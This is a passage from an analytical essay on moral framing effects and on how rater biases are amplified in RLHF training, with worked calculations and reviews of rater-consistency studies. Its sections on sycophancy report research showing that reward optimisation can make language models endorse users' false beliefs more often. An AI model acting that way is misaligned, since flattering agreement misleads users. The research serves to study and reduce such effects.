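Other commentators doubted that the judgements were shortcuts. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, complained that Sunstein had a theory of mistakes but no theory of competent moral judgement. In Push, the bystander uses one man's body as the means of saving five, whereas the death in Switch is a side effect. Similarly, the law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians but sometimes permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some. People who condemn Push and accept Switch may be applying the same principle, even if they can't state it. That would make sense of their judgements, though a widely shared principle can still be mistaken.

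Pizarro and Uhlmann (2005), in *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?*, suggested replacing the external standard with the person's own, so that a judgement is an error if the person who made it would call it one. They cite a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which managers judged an employee who had posted a package late. Both liberal and conservative managers were harsher when the delay had serious consequences. When asked to consider how they would have reacted to a mild outcome, the liberals reduced the punishment, but the conservatives thought it proper to judge by results. By Pizarro and Uhlmann's standard, the same outcome bias is therefore an error in the liberals and a moral opinion in the conservatives. This standard is attractive for psychologists but awkward to apply when training a single model on both groups' answers.

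### Omission bias as error and as principle

Sunstein explains omission bias as an overgeneralisation. Harmful acts usually involve worse intentions and more certain harm than harmful omissions, so people learn to condemn acts more, and they keep doing so even when those differences are absent. Baron also regards the result as an error. Philosophers who defend a distinction between doing and allowing harm, such as Frances Kamm, think that much of this tendency may be correct. On one common version of their view, each of us has a stronger claim not to be killed than to be rescued. This would mean that a health officer who approves the vaccine wrongs the 20 children it kills in a way that she would not wrong the 100 she would otherwise leave to the disease.

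Making the act and the omission more alike does not show which of these readings is right. Spranca and colleagues gave John the same intention in both endings, but we would expect some difference to remain whether people are overgeneralising a rule or applying a correct principle.

Showing people both cases together is more informative, because they should tend to correct a slip once they can see it. Omission bias often persists, and many participants defend it. Ritov (2005), in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules*, therefore separates heuristics, which people apply without noticing, from rules about action that they hold deliberately. Someone with a firm rule against destroying species may refuse to wipe out one species to save five, even when the outcomes are fully spelled out. Baron accepts that such judgements survive reflection, but considers this weak evidence that they are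 correct, because some plain errors about probability also resist long argument.

Reversing the order of the cases tests the principle in another way. If acts are worse than omissions, they are worse whichever one a person reads first. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that the order changed people's answers. In one comparison, 80 per cent of those who read the omission first judged the act to be worse, against 50 per cent of those who read the act first. In another, the figures were 66 and 39 per cent. For a good many participants, the distinction was not a settled principle. People may hold the general rule more steadily than they apply it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked professional philosophers whether saving people by actively killing one person is worse than saving them by letting one die. After one order of cases 54 per cent agreed, and after the other 58 per cent did, which is not a significant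 difference. Calling the rule itself a bias therefore means taking a side on a question that divides professional philosophers almost evenly.

Experimenters can also vary who bears the two risks. The defender's argument is about harming one person for the sake of others, so it is much weaker when the same person faces both dangers. If a parent accepts that a vaccine is safer than the disease but still refuses it for her child, her refusal looks like a mistake on nearly any theory, because the child is not being sacrificed for anyone else. The same is true of the drivers who avoided the safer airbag, unless Koehler and Gershoff are right about the wider harms of betrayal. The compulsory programme in Ritov and Baron's first vaccine experiment is different because some children die so that others may live, and many philosophers would respect that as a reason to refuse.

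### The consistency standard

The test with reversed orders requires no view on whether acts are worse than omissions. It relies on a consistency standard. If two questions have no morally relevant difference, they have the same correct answer, so anyone who answers them differently is wrong at least once. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives the example that someone who thinks it wrong to divert a trolley is committed to thinking it wrong when a speaker with a Scottish accent describes the same event. Utilitarians and their opponents can both agree to that. Even philosophers who deny that moral judgements state truths can say that a person who answers the two questions differently would withdraw one of the answers on reflection.

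The standard can show that there is an error without showing which judgement is wrong. In surveys by Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994), people's choices between life-saving programmes implied that one life saved today was worth 45 lives saved in a hundred years. Yet in another survey, most people said that a single death from pollution next year and one in a century were equally bad. These answers are inconsistent, whatever we owe to future generations. The standard also detects yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one answer to a yes/no question even when the question is reversed. A respondent has made a mistake if they say "no" both when asked whether approving the vaccine is wrong and when asked whether it is acceptable. Tests of language models rely heavily on such comparisons.

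Two answers can be consistent and both wrong. Judging consistency also requires agreement about which questions are equivalent, which people dispute more often than simple examples suggest. Cropper's respondents, for example, may have assumed that better technology would save the future victims anyway. McKenzie (2004) argued that a speaker's choice of words carries information. A doctor who mentions the survival rate may be hinting that the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who takes the hint is not being irrational.

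Changing who acts in a story raises the same problem. In a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), a traveller can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent thought the traveller was morally obliged to shoot when he was "you", compared with 53 per cent when he was "Jim". Some researchers count this as framing. Demaree-Cotton does not, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and that knowledge may be relevant. But philosophers in the same study shifted the other way, from 36 per cent for "you" to 9 per cent for "Jim". This complicates her defence, because it is hard to think of a good reason that would move the two groups in opposite directions.

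### Framing and trust in moral intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong bases a general argument on such inconsistencies. He argues that if we form a belief in circumstances where we ought to know we are unreliable, we need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding it. Framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and we ought to know this. He concludes that in those circumstances, an action seeming wrong to us is not enough to justify believing that it is wrong.

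Demaree-Cotton accepts the demand for reliability but replies that Sinnott-Armstrong never measured how often framing changes the answer. She estimates this from the difference between responses to each version. If 90 per cent of people call an action right under one description and 20 per cent under another, about 70 in every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other version. She applied this method to studies of wording and order, which contained 30 significant effects, and found that on average about 20 per cent of judgements depended on the frame. That is well below the 45 per cent probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is enough to undermine a belief. The 20 per cent figure may even overstate the error, because a person whose answer changes is right under one of the two descriptions. If both descriptions are equally common, framing alone would make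 only about 10 per cent of judgements wrong.

The true figure may be higher for several reasons. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem, where the original difference was 50 percentage points, because it asks for a choice rather than a moral evaluation. Subtraction also misses shifts that cancel out. Outside the laboratory, several frames can act at once. If three frames each had an independent 20 per cent chance of deciding the answer, the chance that at least one did would be about 49 per cent. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection herself and says that nobody had yet studied how frames combine. A judgement can also change in strength without changing direction, which matters a great deal when deciding the length of a prison sentence.

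In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under different frames, using four types of framing, and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence from framing. Demaree-Cotton's reply to the sweeping version of the argument still seems right. The experiments mostly use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm opinions, and they give little reason to think a change of wording would make anyone approve of torturing a child.

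### Useful heuristics and less biased machines

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to treating heuristics as defects. A person who has heard of one foreign city and not another can guess that the familiar one is larger, and will often be right, because people talk more about large cities. The rule works because it suits the environment where people use it. Moral rules may work the same way. Someone who never lies will sometimes do harm by telling the truth, but someone who weighs each lie on its merits will probably approve a surprising number of convenient ones. Sunstein accepts this, and doesn't claim that people would be better off without their heuristics. Still, a rule worth having can lead to the wrong verdict in a particular case. Adler suggests that even the habit of judging by gains and losses might save enough effort to be justified, but that would not make two contradictory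 verdicts both correct.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, apply the argument to language models. They argue that developers who try to remove cognitive biases wrongly assume that these biases do nothing useful and that a model without them would be neutral. A bias may be an adaptation to a particular context, and correcting it means choosing what to put in its place. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car with a bias towards inaction drives on, but a car that turns is not neutral either, because somebody has decided that it should minimise deaths. Developers could keep the biases that work well in practice instead of trying to remove them all, but someone would have to decide what "well" means.

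The article is a comment and reports no experiment, so its case depends on its examples. The car example is a good one because it concerns omission bias, where the correction does depend on a disputed moral view. The article's treatment of framing is less convincing. It defends a preference for the treatment with "90% survival" over the one with "10% mortality" partly by arguing that doctors choose their words with the alternatives in mind. If so, the two descriptions carry different information and the patient isn't inconsistent. Where they carry the same information, a model that recommends the treatment under one description and rejects it under the other gives bad advice to somebody. Gigerenzer's defence is also hard to extend to machines. A heuristic that suits a hurried person with a few familiar choices may not suit a system that answers millions of strangers, and someone would have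 to show that it does.

### Sorting the effects

The table sorts the effects by whether a person could defend them without contradicting herself or relying on a factor that no serious moral theory treats as morally relevant.

| Effect | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Framing by lives saved or lost | Clear error if the descriptions carry the same information | The two verdicts cannot both be right |
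| Order effect | Clear error | People who have read both cases have the same facts in either order |
| Yes–no bias | Clear error | The answers contradict each other |
| Incidental disgust | Clear error where it occurs | A smell in the room has no bearing on the case |
| Erratic dollar awards | Clear error, but mostly noise | Similar cases receive very different awards |
| Omission bias | Disputed; hard to defend when one person bears both risks | Depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it |
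| Outcome bias | Disputed for blame and punishment, an error about the quality of a decision | Luck may affect what someone deserves, but not what she knew |
| Neglect of scale | Disputed when the response is weak, an error when there is none | People may value a species as well as each bird |
| Identifiable victim effect | Disputed | Depends on whether we owe more to a person we can identify |
| Side-effect effect | Defensible | "Intentionally" may be partly a moral word |
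| Harsher blame for acts that suggest a worse intention | Defensible | Intention is relevant to blame |

Some of the disputed effects may be errors in one person and considered views in another. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1986) suggested that standing by while a trapped person dies may be dehumanising, even if the rescue money would save more lives through prevention. Someone who has weighed the numbers and agrees with him is not making the same mistake as a donor who never thought about the numbers, although both may give to the same child.

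## Mathematical models of learning from biased judgements

With a few simplifying assumptions, researchers can calculate what a reward model will learn from raters who share a bias, and how a language model will change when developers train it to score highly on that reward model. The calculations also show how much an observer can learn about people's values from their choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

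For two answers a and b with scores s(a) and s(b), the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer ahead by 1 wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one ahead by 3 wins about 95 per cent. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In effect they invert the formula, which gives the difference in scores as the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

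The formula makes the strong assumptions that each answer has one score for all raters and that disagreement is due to chance. Suppose the answer that rejects the vaccine wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the answer that approves it. Each rater might choose the rejecting answer 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of raters might always choose it and the rest never. The pooled records, and therefore the score, would be the same in both cases.

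The formula also requires choices to be consistent across comparisons. If raters prefer answer a to b 60% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, they must prefer a to c about 69% of the time. Raters can break this rule if they attend to tone in one comparison and to accuracy in the next.

The final assumption is that raters make mistakes mostly when two answers are close in merit, and in both directions. The formula has no separate term for bias, so anything that consistently shifts raters' choices ends up in the scores as if it were merit.

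### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that 101 raters vote independently. If each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, the number of correct votes averages about 61, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51 votes, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls about two standard deviations or more below its average. The majority is therefore right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for a panel of 11.

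If a shared bias makes each rater right only 40 per cent of the time, the average number of correct votes falls to about 40, and the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A panel of 11 would be right about 25 per cent of the time, because a small panel is more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Adding raters makes the majority's answer more consistent in both cases, but in the second case it also makes that answer more likely to be wrong.

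Real raters are not fully independent either. They read the same instructions and often work for the same company. If the judgements of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 101 raters is only about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose preferences shift under prolonged stress, perhaps after weeks of labelling distressing material. A reward model learns the average preference over all the states that raters were in. If stress is common and pushes judgements in one direction, the average moves, even if each rater's stress is unrelated to anyone else's. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes the average less precise. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the shift, because they would agree on the shifted judgement. The paper offers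 this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and has no measurements of stressed raters.

A reward model preserves the proportions in the judgements it learns from rather than taking a majority vote, so a 60 to 40 split produces only a modest difference in score. The next stage of training can amplify that difference until the model gives the favoured answer almost every time.

### How RLHF enlarges a small preference

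If two answers to the vaccine question are equally well written and argued, but omission bias alone makes raters prefer the one that recommends inaction by 60 to 40, the odds in its favour are 60/40, or 1.5. The reward model therefore learns to score that answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the adjusted model's output probabilities are from the original's. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and training without the penalty may produce strange text that happens to score well.

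The exact solution to this trade-off is a model that multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score / penalty weight) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model recommended inaction half the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds of inaction are multiplied by e^0.41, or about 1.5, and the share of inaction rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which matches the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.41 becomes 4.1. The odds are then multiplied by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and the share of inaction rises to about 98 per cent.

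Moving from 50 to 98 per cent inaction raises the average score by about 0.20 and gives a divergence of about 0.61. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by the weight, so it far exceeds the gain at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 0.1 it is about 0.06 and the move is worthwhile.

The table gives the share of answers that recommend inaction after training, for a model that started at 50 per cent and one that started at 10 per cent.

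| Penalty weight | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Even a slight bias can grow this way. If raters prefer inaction by only 52 to 48, a penalty weight of 0.1 turns an even split into 69 per cent for inaction. But the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight, so 0.1 may be a weak penalty in one laboratory's system and a strong one in another's.

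The same process can also remove a bias. Suppose the answer approving the vaccine is clearly better argued, so that unbiased raters would prefer it by 70 to 30, but omission bias reduces the actual preference to 61 to 39. With a weight of 0.1, a model that started with an even split would recommend approval about 99 per cent of the time. The bias has almost no effect on the final model because the raters still prefer approval. Strong optimisation exaggerates the raters' preference for whichever answer they favour, so a bias does most damage where the alternatives are close in merit or where it is large enough to change which one raters prefer. The alternatives are close in many moral dilemmas, since researchers choose dilemmas that have reasonable arguments on both sides.

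### When training makes a behaviour more common

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a language model can write a vast number of them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general conditions under which RLHF makes a behaviour more common. They studied sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that an observer could mark as present or absent in an answer, such as recommending inaction.

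Their first result is a covariance condition. Each answer that the original model might give to a prompt has the same multiplier as before, e^(score / penalty weight). Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour and this multiplier have positive covariance across those answers, meaning that they tend to be high together. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this means that answers with the behaviour have a higher average multiplier than answers without it.

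The size of the change also depends on how evenly the original model's answers were split between sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones. If only 1 per cent were sycophantic, a moderate reward for sycophancy has little effect. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected if it assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes.

When a strong penalty lets the model move only a little, a simpler condition applies, called the mean-gap condition. The behaviour increases if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that do not. This condition can fail when the penalty is weak, because the exponential weights then depend heavily on a few very high scores. Suppose that every answer recommending inaction scores 1, while 90 per cent of those recommending action score 0 and the rest score 5. Inaction has the higher average score (1 against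 0.5), so under a very strong penalty training moves the model slightly towards it. With a penalty weight of 1, however, the answers that score 5 dominate, and a model that began with an even split ends up recommending inaction only about 15 per cent of the time.

The paper also traces the score gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not can create the gap. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log odds in these mixed comparisons. That average can be negative even when sycophantic answers win most of the time. For example, if 90 per cent of them win by 60 to 40 and the other 10 per cent are so bad that they lose by 99 to 1, sycophantic answers win 54 per cent of comparisons overall but score slightly lower on average than the answers they are compared with. Counting how often raters prefer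 sycophancy is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training. If raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, a gap is guaranteed only when the raters' bias towards the behaviour exceeds the reward model's average error by some margin.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the mean-gap condition holds in practice. They took factual quiz questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

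They then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour, using a simpler kind of optimisation called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. As N increased, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it was trained from, although that is a single comparison.

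The direction of these shifts supports the theory, but the 30 to 40 per cent figure is less secure. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing the model to support the user in one and to put accuracy first in the other. Answers written to be supportive may be warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The questions also had right answers, so the experiment does not measure how reward models treat moral dilemmas. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which real training does not have.

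### Why choices cannot separate values from biases

In the vaccine example, raters' choices implied a score gap of 0.41 in favour of inaction. The example assumed that the two answers were equally good and that omission bias caused the whole gap. But any combination of merit difference and bias that adds up to 0.41 would produce the same choices. Raters could have had no bias and good moral reasons to put inaction 0.41 ahead, or action could have been better by 1, with a bias of 1.41 towards inaction reversing the order.

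Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns her values into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can fit the actions if the observer is free to choose a suitable planner.

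Several explanations fit a health officer who consistently acts to save lives. She may value lives and plan rationally. Or she may value deaths and have an anti-rational planner, which always picks the action that is worst by her own standards. Both explanations predict the same action in every situation, because reversing both her values and her planning leaves her actions unchanged. She may also have no values and follow a fixed routine, or her only goal may be to perform exactly the actions that she performs.

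More observation does not resolve this ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Most other ambiguities in this field are milder. For example, an observer who cannot tell whether someone's values are on a scale of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100 can still see which option she prefers. With this ambiguity, an assistant might conclude that the health officer wants the opposite of what she actually wants, and help bring about the wrong outcome.

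When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The anti-rational explanation is almost exactly as simple as the rational one, because it only adds two minus signs. Explanations in which the person has no values, or has the single goal of acting as she does, are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of her would probably be much longer, since it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. They argue for this last claim informally and state it as a conjecture, but the problem of reversed values does not depend on it.

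Yet people often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and which cannot come from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a hand that will almost certainly win, after Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Most people would assume that she wants the money, but this one decision does not show it. Seeing how she reached the decision would help if the observer could interpret her thought process.

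Asking people which of their own judgements are biased gives useful evidence, but using it means assuming that people's reflective opinions are closer to their values than their first reactions are. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the answers depend on culture and even on the order of the questions, so they would need correcting too.

The consistency standard also rests on a mild normative assumption, that nobody has a moral preference for hearing about "survivors" rather than "deaths". Hardly anyone would reject this assumption, although doing so would not contradict any of the data. But philosophers do dispute the corresponding assumption for omission bias, so a developer cannot determine from any amount of preference data whether to remove the 0.41.

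### Building biases into the model of a person

Researchers who accept that assumptions are unavoidable have tried to find good ones. The usual starting point is noisy rationality, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs of answers to actions in general. It assumes that a person is more likely to take better actions and that her errors are random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this goes wrong when errors are systematic. For example, someone who smokes every day but wants to quit would appear to want to smoke.

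One model replaces the noisily rational person with someone who may have false beliefs and who discounts the future hyperbolically, so the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. If a delay of d days divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, then $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days. Someone with this bias will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change her mind on day 30, when she can have the $100 immediately.

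Their program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the person's actions. In one test, a simulated person chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. The new program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café and was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 per cent also thought that she preferred the café.

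The result shows that a model of bias can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same choices. It is weaker evidence that the new conclusion is right, because the margin of error around 54 per cent includes an even split. The simulated person also has no real preference to check against, so the test only compares the program with human judges. Those judges may be good at recognising temptation, which is familiar to everybody, but much worse at recognising biases they share without knowing it.

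A known bias can make someone's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference only to an observer who already knows she is an optimist.

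Usually nobody knows exactly which biases a person has, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans from data. They simulated people moving around a grid seeking rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their next step would take them, and some discounted the future hyperbolically. A neural network learned to imitate how these simulated people planned, and the researchers used it to infer which squares the simulated people valued. They judged each inference by how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values.

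To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone could be consistently anti-rational, so they added a further assumption in each of two versions of the method. In one version, they first observed the person on tasks where her values were known, and in the other they started from a rational planner and adjusted it to fit her behaviour. Across all the simulated people, the two versions obtained about 90 and 86 per cent of the available reward, respectively. The same network obtained 80 per cent when the researchers assumed noisy rationality and 67 per cent when they assumed perfect rationality. When they dropped the rational starting point and provided no known values, it obtained roughly nothing, as one would expect from the theorem.

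However, the network was only an approximate planner, which lowered the reward it obtained. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the learned planners obtained about 87 per cent of the reward, compared with 98 per cent for an exact planner. The exact planner also did well with most of the biased people, as long as they did not act at random. With a person who was rational apart from random errors, it obtained only 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the best approach for now was to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Their evidence comes entirely from simulations on small grids, and real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

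No model of human bias will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead to an enormous error in the inferred values. Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but departs from it on the actions that appear in the data. Such a person is contrived, and the researchers doubt that anyone would meet one in practice.

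The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out people who come to like an option less as its value to them rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding to her. Under this condition, the expected error in the inferred values is at most a constant multiplied by the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the inferred values. Hong and her colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, with both simulated and real human players. Improving a model of human bias should therefore be worthwhile even if the model never becomes perfect.

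Two qualifications matter for RLHF. The researchers assume that enough data would single out one correct set of values, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Their theorem also bounds only the error in the inferred values, and a small error in values can still cause a large change in behaviour. By the theorem's measure, treating raters who choose inaction by 60 to 40 as unbiased is an error of only about 0.02, but in the earlier calculation the same bias led to 98 per cent inaction with a penalty weight of 0.1.

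Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, bases its training objective on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In this account, losses weigh more than equal gains, a bias called loss aversion, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Raters label single answers as good or bad, so the method needs no pairs of answers. Training makes good answers more probable and bad ones less so, with diminishing returns in both directions. Developers can weight bad answers more heavily than good ones, which builds loss aversion into the objective.

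The method describes how people are thought to experience good and bad answers, but does not correct their judgements. If omission bias leads a rater to label approval of the vaccine as bad, training will push the model away from approving it, and giving bad answers more weight will strengthen that push.

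## Studies of the people who rate and label training data

A shared preference of 60 to 40 for inaction can grow to near certainty during training, but the 60 to 40 split in that calculation was invented. Studies of rating work can show whether real raters have such biases and how large they are. Few of these studies use moral dilemmas like the vaccine case. In most, people score a chatbot's answers, judge how harmful a request is or decide whether something breaks a rule.

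### Different scores from the same rater

If a rater scores the same answer twice and the two scores are far apart, at least one score is a poor guide to what she thinks. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two public data sets for such cases. One was PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). In more widely used data sets, the same person rarely rates the same thing twice.

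Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. They kept pairs of prompts with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical prompts score 1). They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms.

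Both rates are hard to interpret. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a rater may have good reason to score different answers differently. A robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave a rate of 55 per cent at the same threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers themselves say that in four of these pairs one request is more harmful than the other, so raters should score them differently.

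The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM in which the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from opinion research for answers that people give when they have no opinion. They class another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers sorted these cases by their own reading of the content. They also selected only inconsistent ones, so the 44 cannot show how common non-attitudes or constructed preferences are. Only four of the 44 concerned ethical or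 political values.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared scores for seven pairs of differently worded requests. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases (47 of 281), a rater's two scores for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

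The average scores help separate bias from noise, and they give evidence of a shared framing effect for only one pair of sentences. The reactor request averaged about 80 in one wording and 65 in the other, so the wording seems to have pushed many raters in the same direction. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app produced almost as many large differences, but their averages were 48 and 49. Raters differed in which question they scored higher, so pooling their scores would cancel most of the differences. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs had equal averages and few large differences.

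Even the two reactor versions may not be equivalent. One mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and a single researcher decided to treat them as equivalent. Without exact repeats, we also can't tell how much the scores would have drifted if the wording had stayed the same. In a follow-up survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) shifted by 15 points or more between equivalent versions.

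### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests. For this claim they measured inconsistency differently, grouping the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and comparing how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme with how widely they varied across random selections of requests scored by the same rater. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than those above the median. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, which averaging would not correct.

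Raters whose scores vary within a theme count as inconsistent, but this variation may reflect careful judgement. PluriHarms contains requests of every degree of harm, so a single theme can include mild and serious ones. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's counts as less consistent than one who gives 90 to every request that mentions children. The measure may partly reflect whether raters judge requests by topic or by detail.

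The 18.6 per cent figure is doubtful too. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters rather than from all of them, and for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may be the sum of these two counts, which is 28 requests, or 18.7 per cent.

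Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, especially in this data set. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they chose a set of requests in which nearly two-thirds fall in the middle of the harm scale. Fewer verdicts would probably flip in a data set with fewer borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

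Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen out such raters in advance. These kinds of traits do slightly affect how severely people rate. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm scores and more educated people gave lower ones, but traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. They see systematic disagreement as a sign of different values, which AI systems should learn to accommodate. Ghafouri and colleagues object that some of the scores may not express any value. Adapting a system to the person who scored "Hello" three different ways, for example, would mean fitting it to noise.

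### Questions about facts and questions about rules

Labels also depend on what the raters have to decide. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in blocks of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. One group of online workers, who did not know about the rule, said whether each feature was present, such as whether a dog in a picture was large. The researchers recorded a violation if any feature was present. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the dog broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each group labelled each of 2,000 pictures or texts.

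People who had read the rule found fewer violations in all four settings. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features, they were also less likely to say that the feature was present. The two methods produced different labels most often in contested cases. Of the meals that divided workers most, 63 per cent received significantly different labels.

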